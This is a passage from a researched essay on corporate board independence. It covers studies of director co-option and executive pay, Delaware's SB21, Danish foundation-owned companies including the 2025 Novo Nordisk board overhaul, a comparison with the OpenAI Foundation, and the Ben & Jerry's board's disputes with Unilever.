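The average of zero therefore seems to reflect gains at some companies and losses at others. This supports the idea behind both models that outsiders are useful only if they can find out what is happening at the company.

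Tung raises two points that call for caution. Directors can ask for internal documents and analysts cannot, so a board might understand a company that analysts find opaque. Managers also influence the index through the guidance they give to analysts. A third reason for caution is that the main estimates use companies that broke the audit committee rule, not the majority rule. In the 2007 draft, the results were weaker when the majority rule defined the groups.

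Companies were also not assigned to the two groups at random. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes*, point out that the companies that had to change had earlier chosen a non-independent board, probably because they differed from the rest in other ways. Comparing changes over time removes fixed differences between companies, but not differences in how they would have developed without the new rules.

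Duchin and colleagues also checked whether directors' expertise explained their results, and found that it had no significant effect on performance. They measured financial expertise, academic posts, and jobs as executives or consultants elsewhere. None of these measures shows whether a director understands the company's products, so the finding should not count against putting technical experts on a technology company's board.

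If the result holds for such companies, it is a reason not to add outsiders without giving them a way to learn about the company. A company whose main dangers lie in research that few outsiders can follow would be near the end of the index, or a better version of it, where outsiders have the most difficulty learning. Such a company has reason to pay for independent technical advice rather than rely on a board of insiders, who would know more but have little distance from the people they supervise.

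### Executive pay

Pay is a simpler test, because the board sets it and the chief executive wants more. In *CEO Compensation and Board Structure* (2009), Vidhi Chhaochharia and Yaniv Grinstein compared companies that had to change their boards with companies that already complied. After controlling for size, performance and industry trends, they found that chief executives' pay fell 17 percent more at the companies that had lacked an independent majority, which suggested that the mandate had worked.

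Katherine Guthrie, Jan Sokolowsky and Kam-Ming Wan re-examined the result in *CEO Compensation and Board Structure Revisited* (2012) and found that two of the 865 companies in the sample accounted for 74 percent of the effect, leaving about 4 of the 17 points for the other 863. A single grant of stock options can greatly change a chief executive's pay in one year, and a couple of such changes can move the average even in a large sample.

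They also found that the separate requirement for an independent compensation committee *increased* pay, particularly at companies where shareholders were otherwise effective monitors. One possible reason is that outside directors who are unsure what a chief executive is worth pay generously to avoid losing a good one. Whatever the reason, this result means one cannot confidently claim that independence mandates restrain pay.

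### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

An independent director can owe her seat to the chief executive she is supposed to supervise. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) measure this by the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, which they call co-option. They assume that chief executives usually have some say in appointments made during their tenure, and do not try to find out who proposed each director.

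The data cover large, medium and small companies in the S&P 1500 index from 1996 to 2010, with nearly 19,000 annual observations. On average, 69 percent of directors were independent, but 47 percent of directors had joined after the chief executive. Only about a third of the average board consisted of independent directors who had joined before the chief executive.

Coles and colleagues then tested how strongly poor stock returns predict the removal of a chief executive. Companies rarely admit to a dismissal, so they counted any departure before the age of 60 as forced. Such departures occurred in 2.5 percent of annual observations. They compared each company with itself over time, so they used only companies with at least one forced departure.

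At a board with average co-option (the share of directors appointed after the chief executive), the sensitivity of chief executive removal to returns was −1.331, where a negative number means that worse returns make removal more likely. With co-option one standard deviation above average, at about 79 percent, the sensitivity was −0.476, almost two-thirds weaker. It was close to zero when all the directors had arrived after the chief executive. The share of independent directors made no significant difference to the sensitivity.

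Co-option was also associated with higher chief executive pay, but not with a matching increase in how much that pay depended on performance. Coles and colleagues found similar patterns when they counted only independent directors who had joined after the chief executive. Independent directors who had joined earlier were associated with closer monitoring.

The bargaining model suggests a less worrying explanation. A chief executive who has done the job well for ten years will have seen many directors arrive, and a sensible board will not dismiss him for one bad year. Coles and colleagues partly address this by removing the statistical link between co-option and time in office, and their result still holds, but time in office is not the same as proven ability. Their measure of dismissal is also rough. In the same analysis, heavily co-opted boards lost chief executives under 60 more often overall,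 so the finding is only that removals followed stock returns less closely.

The 2003 rules provided a further test because companies that had to add independent directors quickly appointed them under the current chief executive. For example, suppose a board of ten has four independent directors, all appointed before the chief executive took office. If the company complies by replacing two long-serving insiders with independent directors, the independent share of the board rises from 40 to 60 percent. Independent directors who predate the chief executive still make up 40 percent of the board, while co-option, the share of directors appointed after the chief executive took office, rises by 20 points. Coles and colleagues used these forced appointments to isolate the effect of co-option and reported results broadly in line with their main ones.

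Friendship and shared background may matter too. In a study that Tung describes, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim examined Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. They looked for five ties between each director and the chief executive: attending the same university at about the same time, having served in the military, and sharing a home region, an academic discipline or an industry. They classified a director with two or more of these ties as socially dependent.

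Hwang and Kim found that boards with a conventionally independent majority paid their chief executives no less than other boards did. Where a majority of directors were both conventionally and socially independent, total pay averaged $3.3 million less, compared with a sample average of $12.8 million. Boards without such a majority were also less likely to replace the chief executive. Hwang and Kim did not control for how many directors had joined after the chief executive, so some of the effect they attribute to shared background may be due to co-option.

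Companies seem to have used this gap in the rules. *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance* (Wintoki and Xi, 2019) presents evidence that after Sarbanes-Oxley, companies replaced insiders with socially connected outsiders. Others complied partly by reclassifying directors, according to *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). The article calls some of the changes window dressing, but it mainly finds that boards without an independent majority had generally suited their companies before the law.

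The gap would be hard to close with a longer list of banned ties. A rule that disqualified everyone from the chief executive's industry or region would exclude many useful directors and still miss friendships formed elsewhere. A rule about timing or appointment is easier to write. For example, a charter could have an outside body fill some of the seats, so that the chief executive has no bargaining power over them.

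### Investment funds

The NYSE exempted mutual funds from most of its 2003 rules because federal law already regulated them heavily. A mutual fund pools savers' money and has its own board, but it usually has no staff. The management company that set it up, called the adviser, runs it for a fee. The savers pay this fee out of their pooled money, which creates a conflict of interest between them and the adviser.

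The Investment Company Act of 1940 requires at least 40 percent of a fund's directors to be independent, meaning they have no ties to the fund or its adviser. A majority of the independent directors must also approve the renewal of the adviser's contract, normally every year, so they can block renewal even when they are a minority of the full board.

In 2003 investigators found that some fund advisers had let favoured clients trade in ways that cost ordinary savers money. The SEC responded in 2004 with a rule that would have raised the minimum share of independent directors on fund boards to 75 percent and required an independent chair. The rule applied to funds that relied on certain exemptions from the 1940 Act, as most did.

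The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued the SEC over the rule. In June 2005 a federal appeals court held that the SEC had the authority to set such conditions but had not properly considered their costs, or the alternative of making funds disclose whether their chair was independent. The SEC readopted the rule about a week later. In April 2006 the court struck down the two requirements because the SEC had based its new cost estimates on material that the public had no chance to comment on. The SEC never reinstated them. The court did not decide whether a board with 75 percent independent directors would have protected savers better.

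Research on whether independent boards benefit fund investors is mixed. In *Board Structure and Fee-Setting in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry* (1997), Peter Tufano and Matthew Sevick found lower fees at funds with smaller boards and a larger share of independent directors. They also found some evidence that funds which paid their independent directors relatively well charged higher fees. In *Do Independent Directors and Chairmen Matter?* (2007), Stephen Ferris and Xuemin Yan found that neither the board's independence nor the chair's was related to a fund's overall performance or its likelihood of being involved in a scandal.

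The two findings can both be true. Independent directors review fees every year and can compare them with other funds' fees, but they might learn of improper trading inside the adviser only if someone tells them. However, funds also choose how many independent directors to have above the minimum, and an adviser that intends to charge modest fees may be more willing to accept a strict board. The fee result is therefore open to the same doubt as the early studies of companies.

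### Controlled companies and Meta

A controlled company, in which one holder or group has more than half of the votes, does not need a majority of independent directors or independent pay and nominating committees, but it must disclose that it is using the exemption. It still needs an independent audit committee. Limited partnerships and companies in bankruptcy proceedings have similar exemptions.

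Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is the most prominent example among companies that develop AI. Its Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares, most of which belong to its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, carry ten. Someone who holds 14 percent of a company's shares, all with ten votes, has about 62 percent of the votes if everyone else's shares have one. Zuckerberg has held roughly 61 percent of Meta's votes in recent years, according to the annual proxy statements that the company sends to shareholders before they vote.

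Meta has nevertheless had a majority of directors whom its board classes as independent. They can advise Zuckerberg, question him and approve the accounts. They could also formally dismiss him as chief executive, but he has enough votes to replace them. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, but his votes have defeated the proposals.

Meta's independent directors are financially independent of management, but they keep their seats only with the support of the chief executive, who is also the controlling shareholder. Removing the exemption for controlled companies would change little at Meta, which already meets the standard voluntarily. A rule that let other shareholders elect some of the directors would do more to make the board independent of him.

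The same exemption could protect an executive who controls a company, but it would also cover a company in which a charity held most of the votes, where it could serve the mission. The charity could fill the board with its own employees, whom the listing rules would otherwise count as insiders.

### Delaware's 2025 amendments

A controlling stockholder who does business with the company can take value from the other stockholders. Delaware's courts have long policed such deals, partly by asking whether the directors who approved them were really independent. They have considered friendships and donations that the stock exchanges ignore.

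In 2003 a judge refused to treat two Stanford University professors as independent because of ties that, as Tung points out, NYSE rules did not specifically prohibit. The board of the software company Oracle had appointed the two to decide whether the company should pursue a lawsuit against some of its own directors. One of the accused directors was another Stanford professor, who had taught one of the two. Another was a Stanford graduate who had directed millions of dollars to the university, and Oracle's chief executive had also given it millions. Tung concluded that having judges examine the facts afterwards may work better than any list of banned relationships drawn up in advance.

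In March 2025, Delaware's legislature passed Senate Bill 21, which created a heightened presumption that a listed company's directors are disinterested if they meet the exchange's independence criteria. If a controlling stockholder is involved, the board must also apply the criteria to the director's ties with that stockholder. A plaintiff can still overcome the presumption, but the criteria behind it were not designed to detect friendships.

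The law also made it easier for controlling stockholders to protect their deals from lawsuits. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court had held that a controller who wanted the most lenient review needed approval from both independent directors and a majority of the other stockholders. Either approval is now enough unless the controller is taking the company private, as Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* explains. According to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026), courts cannot award damages over a deal that meets the conditions, or order remedies such as cancelling it.

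According to Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the statute for the state, supporters of the bill feared that companies would move their legal home out of Delaware, which earns substantial revenue from them. Opponents argued that the law was unconstitutional.

Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder in the power company Clearway Energy, brought the challenge after suing over Clearway's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling stockholder. According to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*, the statute applied to earlier transactions unless a lawsuit was pending or completed by February 17, 2025. Rutledge filed shortly after the statute became law. He argued that it took away the power of Delaware's Court of Chancery to do justice in individual cases and wiped out claims stockholders already had.

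On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* lists the two questions before the court, both about the legislature's constitutional powers. The ruling therefore leaves open how much evidence of friendship or gratitude a plaintiff needs to defeat the presumption.

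## Danish foundation-owned companies and the Novo Nordisk board

In Denmark the controlling shareholder of a large company is often a foundation that has no owners of its own. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that foundations control a quarter of the country's 100 largest corporations, including the shipping company Maersk, the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

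A foundation that controls a Danish company has a purpose written into its charter and enough votes to choose the company's board. It therefore has far more power to defend that purpose than an independent director does. In October 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation used this power to replace most of Novo Nordisk's board, including its independent directors.

### How a foundation owns a company

Typically, a founder nearing the end of his career gives a controlling block of shares to a new foundation and can never take it back. Philea's *2024 Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024) sets out the Danish legal definition. A foundation has its own assets and at least one specified purpose, its board governs independently of the founder, and no outside person or company holds property rights in it. A foundation that trades, or holds a controlling stake in a company that does, is an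 enterprise foundation.

The founder picks the foundation's first board, which then usually elects its own members. At Carlsberg, however, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the foundation's whole board. A board can be independent of the founder and still include the founder's relatives, who make up around 10 percent of foundation board members in Hansmann and Thomsen's data. The company's employees have a legal right to elect a third of the foundation's board, but they used it at only 21 percent of the foundations.

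Foundation directors receive a fixed fee averaging about $13,000 a year and no share options. Outside shareholders cannot vote them out, and a hostile bidder cannot buy control of the company. Standard economic theory predicts that people in this position will oversee the company poorly.

Danish law does not require an enterprise foundation to have a charitable purpose, and at many foundation-owned companies the mission is largely the company's own long-term health. The Hempel Foundation, which owns a paint maker, must first secure the continuation and development of the company. It gives to cultural, scientific and other good causes only after it has met that aim. At such companies, a director who cares about the mission and a director who cares about profit will usually vote the same way.

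The structure is rare in the United States because a 1969 tax law stops private foundations from holding more than 20 percent of a business's voting shares. The best-known remaining example is the chocolate maker Hershey, which a school trust has controlled for about a century.

### What Danish law and the governance code require

An enterprise foundation must have at least three board members, and the Danish Business Authority reviews its registration, according to Philanthropy Advocacy's *2020 Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2020). State supervision after registration is light. The regulator checks that a foundation obeys the law and its own charter, but cannot intervene in business decisions. It can replace board members only for gross violations, and mismanaging the company does not count as one. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent case, involving a foundation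 created to evade creditors. Private parties generally have no standing to sue over mismanagement.

Most of the independence requirements are in a code of recommendations on good governance. The law firm HjulmandKaptain's *Recommendations on Professional Foundations Management* explains that the Danish Act on Commercial Foundations provides for a committee to write these recommendations. The code works by "comply or explain". In Lauritzen Fonden's annual *Statutory report on foundation governance* (2024), for example, the board goes through the recommendations one by one.

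Two of the recommendations bear on independence:

- At least one third of the foundation's board should be independent. The committee added this figure in 2025, according to *Justerede anbefalinger for god fondsledelse 2025* (2025). An older version, which Bygningsfonden Den Blå Planet reproduces in its own return, asked only for "a suitable number".
- Most members of the foundation's board should not also sit on the board or in the senior management of a subsidiary, unless the subsidiary is a wholly owned holding company.

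A nine-seat foundation board can therefore follow the code with three independent members, whereas California would require five disinterested ones. The board can also have none if it explains why. The Danish code recommends less independence than most American rules require, but the second recommendation addresses whether the people who control a company also run it, which those rules mostly don't cover.

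According to HjulmandKaptain, the foundation board's only duty is to the foundation's interests. A member who also sits on the company's board also owes a duty to the company, much as a director on both of OpenAI's boards has two duties.

Other European countries may adopt similar rules. Philea (2026) describes a new model law for enterprise foundations, which would require at least three board members and make them responsible for overseeing both the foundation and its subsidiaries. National legislators can adopt all, part or none of it.

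### Managerial distance

Danish foundations differ in how separate they are from their companies. At one extreme, the same people form both boards, and the foundation has no staff or office. At the other, the boards share no members, and the foundation owns several companies and has its own premises. Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, called this separation "managerial distance" and predicted that more of it would be associated with better company results, up to a point, because distant directors would look at the company as an owner does.

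In the 2018 version, which renames the measure the Foundation Governance Index, they started with a list of some 1,100 foundations. They kept those that had more than half the votes in a company of reasonable size, for example one with at least 50 employees. This left 110 companies, which they followed from 2003 to 2008. Each could score a point for any of six features:

| Feature | The company scores a point if |
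|---|---|
| Board separation | No more than two people sit on both boards |
| Private co-owners | Outsiders hold some of the shares, which do not trade publicly |
| Listed shares | Outsiders hold some of the shares, which trade on the stock exchange |
| Several companies | The foundation owns at least one other company |
| Separate office | The foundation and the company have different addresses |
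| Charitable purpose | The foundation's charter states a general charitable purpose |

The highest possible score is five, since a company cannot have both private co-owners and listed shares under these definitions. A foundation would score four if it had its own office, a general charitable purpose and one director on the company's board, and owned 60 percent of a single listed company. If the same six people made up both boards, it would score three.

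Companies with higher scores were more profitable. Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average return of 5 percent. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for the others.

Returns were highest where some members of the foundation's board, but no more than a quarter, also sat on the company's board. Hansmann and Thomsen put this overlap at one or two people and suggest that these people keep the foundation informed without taking it over. This fits the finding from American listed companies that outsiders help where they can learn about the business. But only 7 percent of the companies, about eight, had no shared directors, so their low returns are weak evidence against full separation.

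About 6.5 percent of the companies changed their chief executive each year, which is low by international standards. The odds of a change were 1.6 times higher for each extra point on the index, with some evidence that the link was stronger when profits were poor. The data do not distinguish dismissals from retirements. Still, foundation boards at some distance from the company appear more willing to replace its chief executive, or at least to let the company's board do so.

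Hansmann and Thomsen also measured conventional board independence, using the share of managers on each company's board, and found no significant relationship with profitability.

#### Whether distance causes better results

A profitable company can more easily list its shares, and its foundation can more easily buy other companies and rent an office. Success might therefore produce a high score. Hansmann and Thomsen themselves say that the gap between 6.4 and 3.8 percent looks too large for governance alone to explain.

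They offer two arguments that at least part of the effect runs from governance to profit. First, foundation directors told them that nobody had thought much about board overlap, and most boards reflected the founder's family and friends. If the structures arose more or less by accident, companies did not choose them to suit their prospects.

To test whether success produced separation, the researchers calculated 1998 index scores for 84 of the companies. These scores predicted profits in 2003–2008, while profits in 1998 did not. Companies with higher profits in 1998 had lower scores later, the opposite of what one would expect if success produced separation. However, a single year's profit is a noisy measure, and the researchers concede that a five-year average might have given a different answer.

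The association also weakened in a test that compared each company only with itself over time. That test is not very informative, because the scores barely changed in five years and the statistical model explained little. None of the six features was significant when tested separately, and only outside ownership came close, so the study does not show that a foundation would raise its profits by removing two shared directors.

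Danish savings banks, which the main study leaves out, are the nearest thing to an experiment. A 1988 law let cooperative savings associations become listed companies controlled by foundations, and the rules required each foundation to draw most of its board from the bank's board. Only six of the 17 associations that converted survived to 2009, and critics partly blamed the foundations for failing to monitor the banks' risks. In 2011 the legislature reversed the overlap rule and barred the chair of a savings bank from also chairing its foundation.

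The banks had different boards from the other companies, but they also went through a financial crisis and had no admired founder. Hansmann and Thomsen think the founder may be important, because foundation directors often describe their job as carrying out the founder's wishes. If that is right, the directors' attachment to a purpose helps explain why the banks' results differed from those of the other companies.

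### Profits, survival and social ratings

Earlier Danish comparisons found that foundation-owned companies earned about the same return on equity as family-owned and widely held ones, with steadier earnings. Hansmann and Thomsen list several reasons for caution. Foreign buyers often take over Denmark's most profitable companies, which removes them from the stock exchange and the comparison, while foundations generally refuse to sell. Foundations also have limited access to capital and may fund only their best projects. Research from 2014 found that the smaller foundation-owned companies did worse than their peers and the larger ones did better.

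Thomsen's later work is more favourable. Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, a business school's account of a talk by Thomsen, describes a study of 318 listed companies from 2000 to 2020. The study found that companies in which a foundation held more than 20 percent were more profitable than family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries. Listed companies tend to be large, so this agrees with the earlier result on size.

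Half of the companies in the 2018 study had been under foundation control for more than five decades, and *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* calls foundations a "uniquely long-term ownership type". Some of this longevity arises because many charters require the foundation to keep its majority. Companies with such charters cannot be bought, so they will remain independent for a long time even if their managers are mediocre.

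Profit and survival are good measures for a foundation like Hempel's, whose first purpose is the company itself. Environmental, social and governance ratings are somewhat better measures for foundations with wider purposes. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports a study across 28 countries in which foundation-owned companies scored about 8 percentage points higher on these ratings than conventional ones. However, a high rating does not show that a company would withdraw a profitable product.

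### The dispute at Novo Nordisk

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has more than 70 percent of the company's votes but only about a quarter of its shares, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Forces Board Overhaul, Proposes Ex-CEO as Interim Chair*. Other investors therefore cannot outvote the foundation on any decision that needs only a simple majority.

In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground in the American market for weight-loss drugs to Eli Lilly and to sellers of cheaper copies. In May, Lars Rebien Sørensen joined its board, at first as an observer. He had been the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016 and had chaired the Novo Nordisk Foundation since 2018, according to Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk* (2025). The company also replaced its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, with Mike Doustdar.

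On October 21, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the board and the foundation had failed to agree on the board's membership. The chair, Helge Lund, said the board had proposed adding some new skills while keeping continuity, but the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". Because the foundation controlled most of the votes, the board decided that calling a shareholder meeting to elect new members was in the company's interest. Lund, the vice chair Henrik Poulsen and five independent directors would not stand for election.

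Five of the twelve directors stayed. Four were employee representatives, and the fifth was Kasim Kutay, who runs the foundation's investment company, Novo Holdings. Novo Nordisk classes Kutay as not independent.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation gave business reasons for proposing Sørensen as chair. He would serve for two to three years, support the new management's plans, help the company to grow again and find a successor. Sørensen criticised the old board for responding too slowly to the problems in the United States, according to Finance News Network's *Novo Nordisk Boosts Board with Industry Veterans*.

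Twenty-four days after the announcement, on November 14, shareholders elected Sørensen as chair, Cees de Jong as vice chair, and Britt Meelby Jensen and Stephan Engels as directors (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Another candidate, former Pfizer executive Mikael Dolsten, had withdrawn for personal reasons.

Some investors disliked the outcome. Fortune (2025) quoted one observer with nearly 20 years' experience who could not recall such a large shake-up at a company of that size. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which held 1.6 percent of the shares at the end of 2025, abstained on Sørensen's election. The fund cited concerns about shareholder protection when it announced that it would abstain again on his re-election in March 2026 (Chopping, 2026, *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*).

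In February 2026 Novo Nordisk nominated two people with long careers in the drug industry, Jan van de Winkel and Ramona Sequeira, and confirmed the nomination of Helena Saxon, whom the foundation had put forward the previous autumn. Insider.gr's *Η Νovo Nordisk ενισχύει το Δ.Σ της με δυο βετεράνους της φαρμακοβιομηχανίας* treated the first two nominations as a test of Sørensen's promise to strengthen the board's expertise, and noted that the shares had fallen 49 percent in a year. The old board was in office for most of that period, so the fall does not show who was right.

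#### Independence without authority

Nobody in this dispute accused the departing directors of being too close to management. The five whom the company called independent had the kind of distance that listing rules require. But like Meta's independent directors, they depended on the controlling shareholder for their seats, so that distance did not protect them when the shareholder wanted other people on the board.

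Sørensen, by contrast, used to run the company, and Deccan Herald lists him as "not independent". But he leads the foundation, which is bound by its founders' purpose, and he has its votes behind him. He is therefore better placed than any of the five to overrule management for the sake of the mission, even though an independence rule would not count him as independent.

The episode shows that a controlling foundation can replace a board in under a month. A foundation could use the same votes to make the company accept lower sales for the public's benefit. The episode is weaker evidence about whether a foundation will put its purpose ahead of money, because both sides wanted Novo Nordisk to sell more medicine and disagreed about who should oversee that.

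The two boards are also less separate than before. Novo Holdings announced that Sørensen was handing its chair to Lars Green, another member of the foundation's board, but Sørensen remained chair of the foundation. The foundation's directors must now judge a company board that their own chair leads. The 2011 law would forbid this arrangement at a savings bank. Hansmann and Thomsen's index would hardly reflect it, because the index counts the people who sit on both boards, regardless of which posts they hold.

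Denmark's business elite is small, which may make it harder for foundations to find detached outsiders. Green also sits on the board of H. Lundbeck, a drug maker with another foundation as a major owner. That foundation has hired Novo Nordisk's outgoing finance director, Karsten Munk Knudsen, as its next chief executive, according to B.T.'s *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden* (2026).

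### The comparison with the OpenAI Foundation

In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Orberg group OpenAI and the clothing company Patagonia with Novo Nordisk, Ikea and Carlsberg as businesses under nonprofit control. They call for legal reforms to balance such companies' financial needs with the integrity of their missions. OpenAI's formal structure closely resembles Novo Nordisk's. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26 percent of OpenAI's equity, about the same share as the Novo Nordisk Foundation holds in Novo Nordisk, and OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the OpenAI Foundation controls the company.

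The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that critics contrast the OpenAI Foundation with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which they say has a fully independent board, well-established norms of transparency, and large, predictable annual grants. The OpenAI Foundation shares all but one of its directors with the company and at the time had only begun to make substantial grants. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, presents the close tie as an advantage because the foundation will have more to give away if the company succeeds.

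The point about grants fairly describes what the two foundations do, but the law does not explain their behavior. Neither Danish enterprise foundations nor the OpenAI Foundation must give away a minimum amount. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the 5 percent annual payout required of private foundations.

The January 2026 article's phrase "fully independent" overstated the separation between the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the company, because the foundation's chair had become chair of the company's board two months earlier. The foundation is also not typical of Denmark. In Hansmann and Thomsen's sample, 39 percent of the companies had boards that overlapped completely with their foundation's, which is even less separation than at OpenAI. Companies that shared more than two directors with their foundation were less profitable on average than the others.

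## Ben & Jerry's independent board

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, had a contract that barred the owner from removing them, a protection Novo Nordisk's independent directors lacked against their shareholder. In December 2025 a new owner changed the rules on who could serve, and by late January none of the independent directors was left.

The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326 million, or $43.60 a share (Unilever, 2000). The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, had long used the brand for political campaigns, and the merger agreement set up a board to protect this "social mission" after the sale.

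### What the merger agreement gave each side

Cohen's *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022) reproduces the agreement signed by Conopco, Unilever's American subsidiary. The agreement fixed the board at eleven seats. The chief executive has one, Unilever fills one, and a company called Meadowbrook Lane originally filled two. The other seven are "Class I" seats, which went to members of the old board who wanted to stay and to people they chose.

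Class I directors serve one-year terms. Each year a majority of them names the candidates for all seven seats, and Unilever, as the only shareholder, must elect those candidates. Unilever can remove a Class I director only if a majority of the class asks for it in writing. The directors were independent of Unilever because Unilever did not choose them; the agreement sets no test of pay, employment or family ties for these seats.

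| Matter | Who decides under the agreement |
|---|---|
| Social mission and "essential integrity" of the brand | The board has "primary responsibility" |
| New products, product standards, marketing content and use of the trademark | The chief executive, but a board majority can veto actions that it reasonably finds inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity |
| Hiring, paying and removing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting in good faith a committee of two: Cohen and Greenfield, or directors who take their places if they leave the board |
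| Annual business plan | Unilever, if it cannot agree with the board and the chief executive |
| Finance, operations and everything else | Unilever |

The board can use its veto to stop a product or an advertisement, but not to compel anyone to launch or publish one. The veto covers only the chief executive's actions, not Unilever's, although a separate clause forbids Unilever to prevent Ben & Jerry's from meeting its obligations.

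Enforcement was the weakest part of the agreement. Two named people, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, could sue jointly over matters such as staff benefits, the living wage policy and operations in Vermont. Individual directors could sue over a wrongful removal or a refused appointment. These rights were narrower than Food Online (2000) reported when it wrote that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, for violating the agreement. Only the parties to the agreement could enforce the terms on the social mission and the brand. After the merger, those parties were Unilever's subsidiary and Ben & Jerry's itself, so Ben & Jerry's would have to sue its own parent, and no director had express authority to bring that case.

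Ronald Soiefer, Unilever's chief counsel at the time, thought the arrangement would last. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," he said, as quoted in the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). The foundation, a charity that the ice cream company funds, filed this brief jointly with the independent directors. The brief's account of the later disputes consists of allegations, not findings.

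### The boycott, the sale and the settlement

According to the brief, the board kept a Vermont factory open, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. These decisions probably caused Unilever little trouble outside ice cream. In 2021, however, after a vote by the independent board, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in what it called "Occupied Palestinian Territory".

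The brief says that Unilever supported the decision at first, but the parent company then bore much of the harm. The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott* reports that investors sued Unilever for not telling them about the boycott immediately, but a judge dismissed the case. Unilever later argued in a court filing that controversy over the brand had shut it out of contracts with American state agencies, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Unilever slams Ben & Jerry's lawsuit* (2025).

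In June 2022 Unilever announced that it was selling the Israeli business to Avi Zinger, whose company already held the local licence. The independent directors sued in July and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that holds things in place until a trial. On August 22 Judge Andrew Carter refused because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, Just Food reported. He refused even though both sides had agreed in the merger agreement that any breach would cause irreparable damage. Unilever had announced that the sale closed in June, before the directors sued.

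They settled in December 2022, and the ice cream stayed on sale across Israel and the West Bank. The directors had lost on the decision itself, but they obtained money and more detailed promises. By the brief's account, Unilever agreed to:

- respect the board's primary responsibility for the mission and the brand;
- give $5 million to organisations that the board's chair would designate, subject to consent that Unilever could not unreasonably withhold;
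- pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to Canaan Fair Trade, a group that supports Palestinian farmers.

The settlement also confirmed the board's authority over public statements about the social mission, according to the brief.

### Public statements and the chief executive

The directors returned to court in November 2024, claiming that Unilever had blocked four calls for a ceasefire in Gaza and had threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members (Fortune, 2024). They later alleged that Peter ter Kulve, the head of Unilever's ice cream business, had stopped a post for Inauguration Day in January 2025 because it mentioned Donald Trump. The post was about the minimum wage, healthcare, abortion and climate change. Unilever called the allegations "meritless" in a statement to Fortune (2025).

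According to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026), Unilever argued that the directors had no standing to bring many of their claims, that the parent kept ultimate authority, and that the social mission had to remain nonpartisan. Ben & Jerry's charter offers some support to both sides. Its mission statement begins with the words "progressive, nonpartisan", which helps an owner that objects to attacks on a president. But the statement also deplores the level of American military spending and commits the company to "nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice", which fits a call for a ceasefire fairly well.

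Even if the directors were right about the mission, they could not publish anything alone, because the company's marketing staff worked for the chief executive, who depended on Unilever for his job. A veto is more useful to a board that wants to stop a product release than to one that wants its company to speak out.

The chief executive, Dave Stever, had worked at Ben & Jerry's for more than thirty years and cooperated with the board. The brief alleges that ter Kulve told him in February 2024, "You need to fix your board," and added that he would otherwise get rid of the directors or fire Stever. A year later, another Unilever executive allegedly advised Stever to limit the directors' access to management, which would also have cut off their information.

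On March 3, 2025, Unilever told the board that it intended to replace Stever within days. The directors allege that they had four days to respond, did not receive the documents they asked for, and had not yet formed the committee that Unilever was supposed to consult. Unilever says it offered Stever another role at the ice cream business and he chose to step down. The agreement gave the directors a right to be consulted but no veto, so winning on this point would probably not have kept Stever in the job.

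Greenfield resigned from the company in September 2025. In a letter that Fortune (2025) quotes, he wrote that the independence he and Cohen had negotiated was gone.

### The case against the chair

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, with ter Kulve as chief executive, and kept a stake of just under 20 percent. By then the owner had built a case against the chair of Ben & Jerry's board, Anuradha Mittal, a director since 2007 and chair since 2018.

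The case began with an audit of the foundation, of which Mittal was a trustee, followed by an investigation by external advisers. RetailDetail's *Magnum ousts Ben & Jerry's chair* (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, describes an investigation into conflicts of interest at the foundation. In November 2025 Magnum said in a filing that the chair "no longer meets the criteria" for the board, but Israel National News noted that Magnum gave no details of the criteria.

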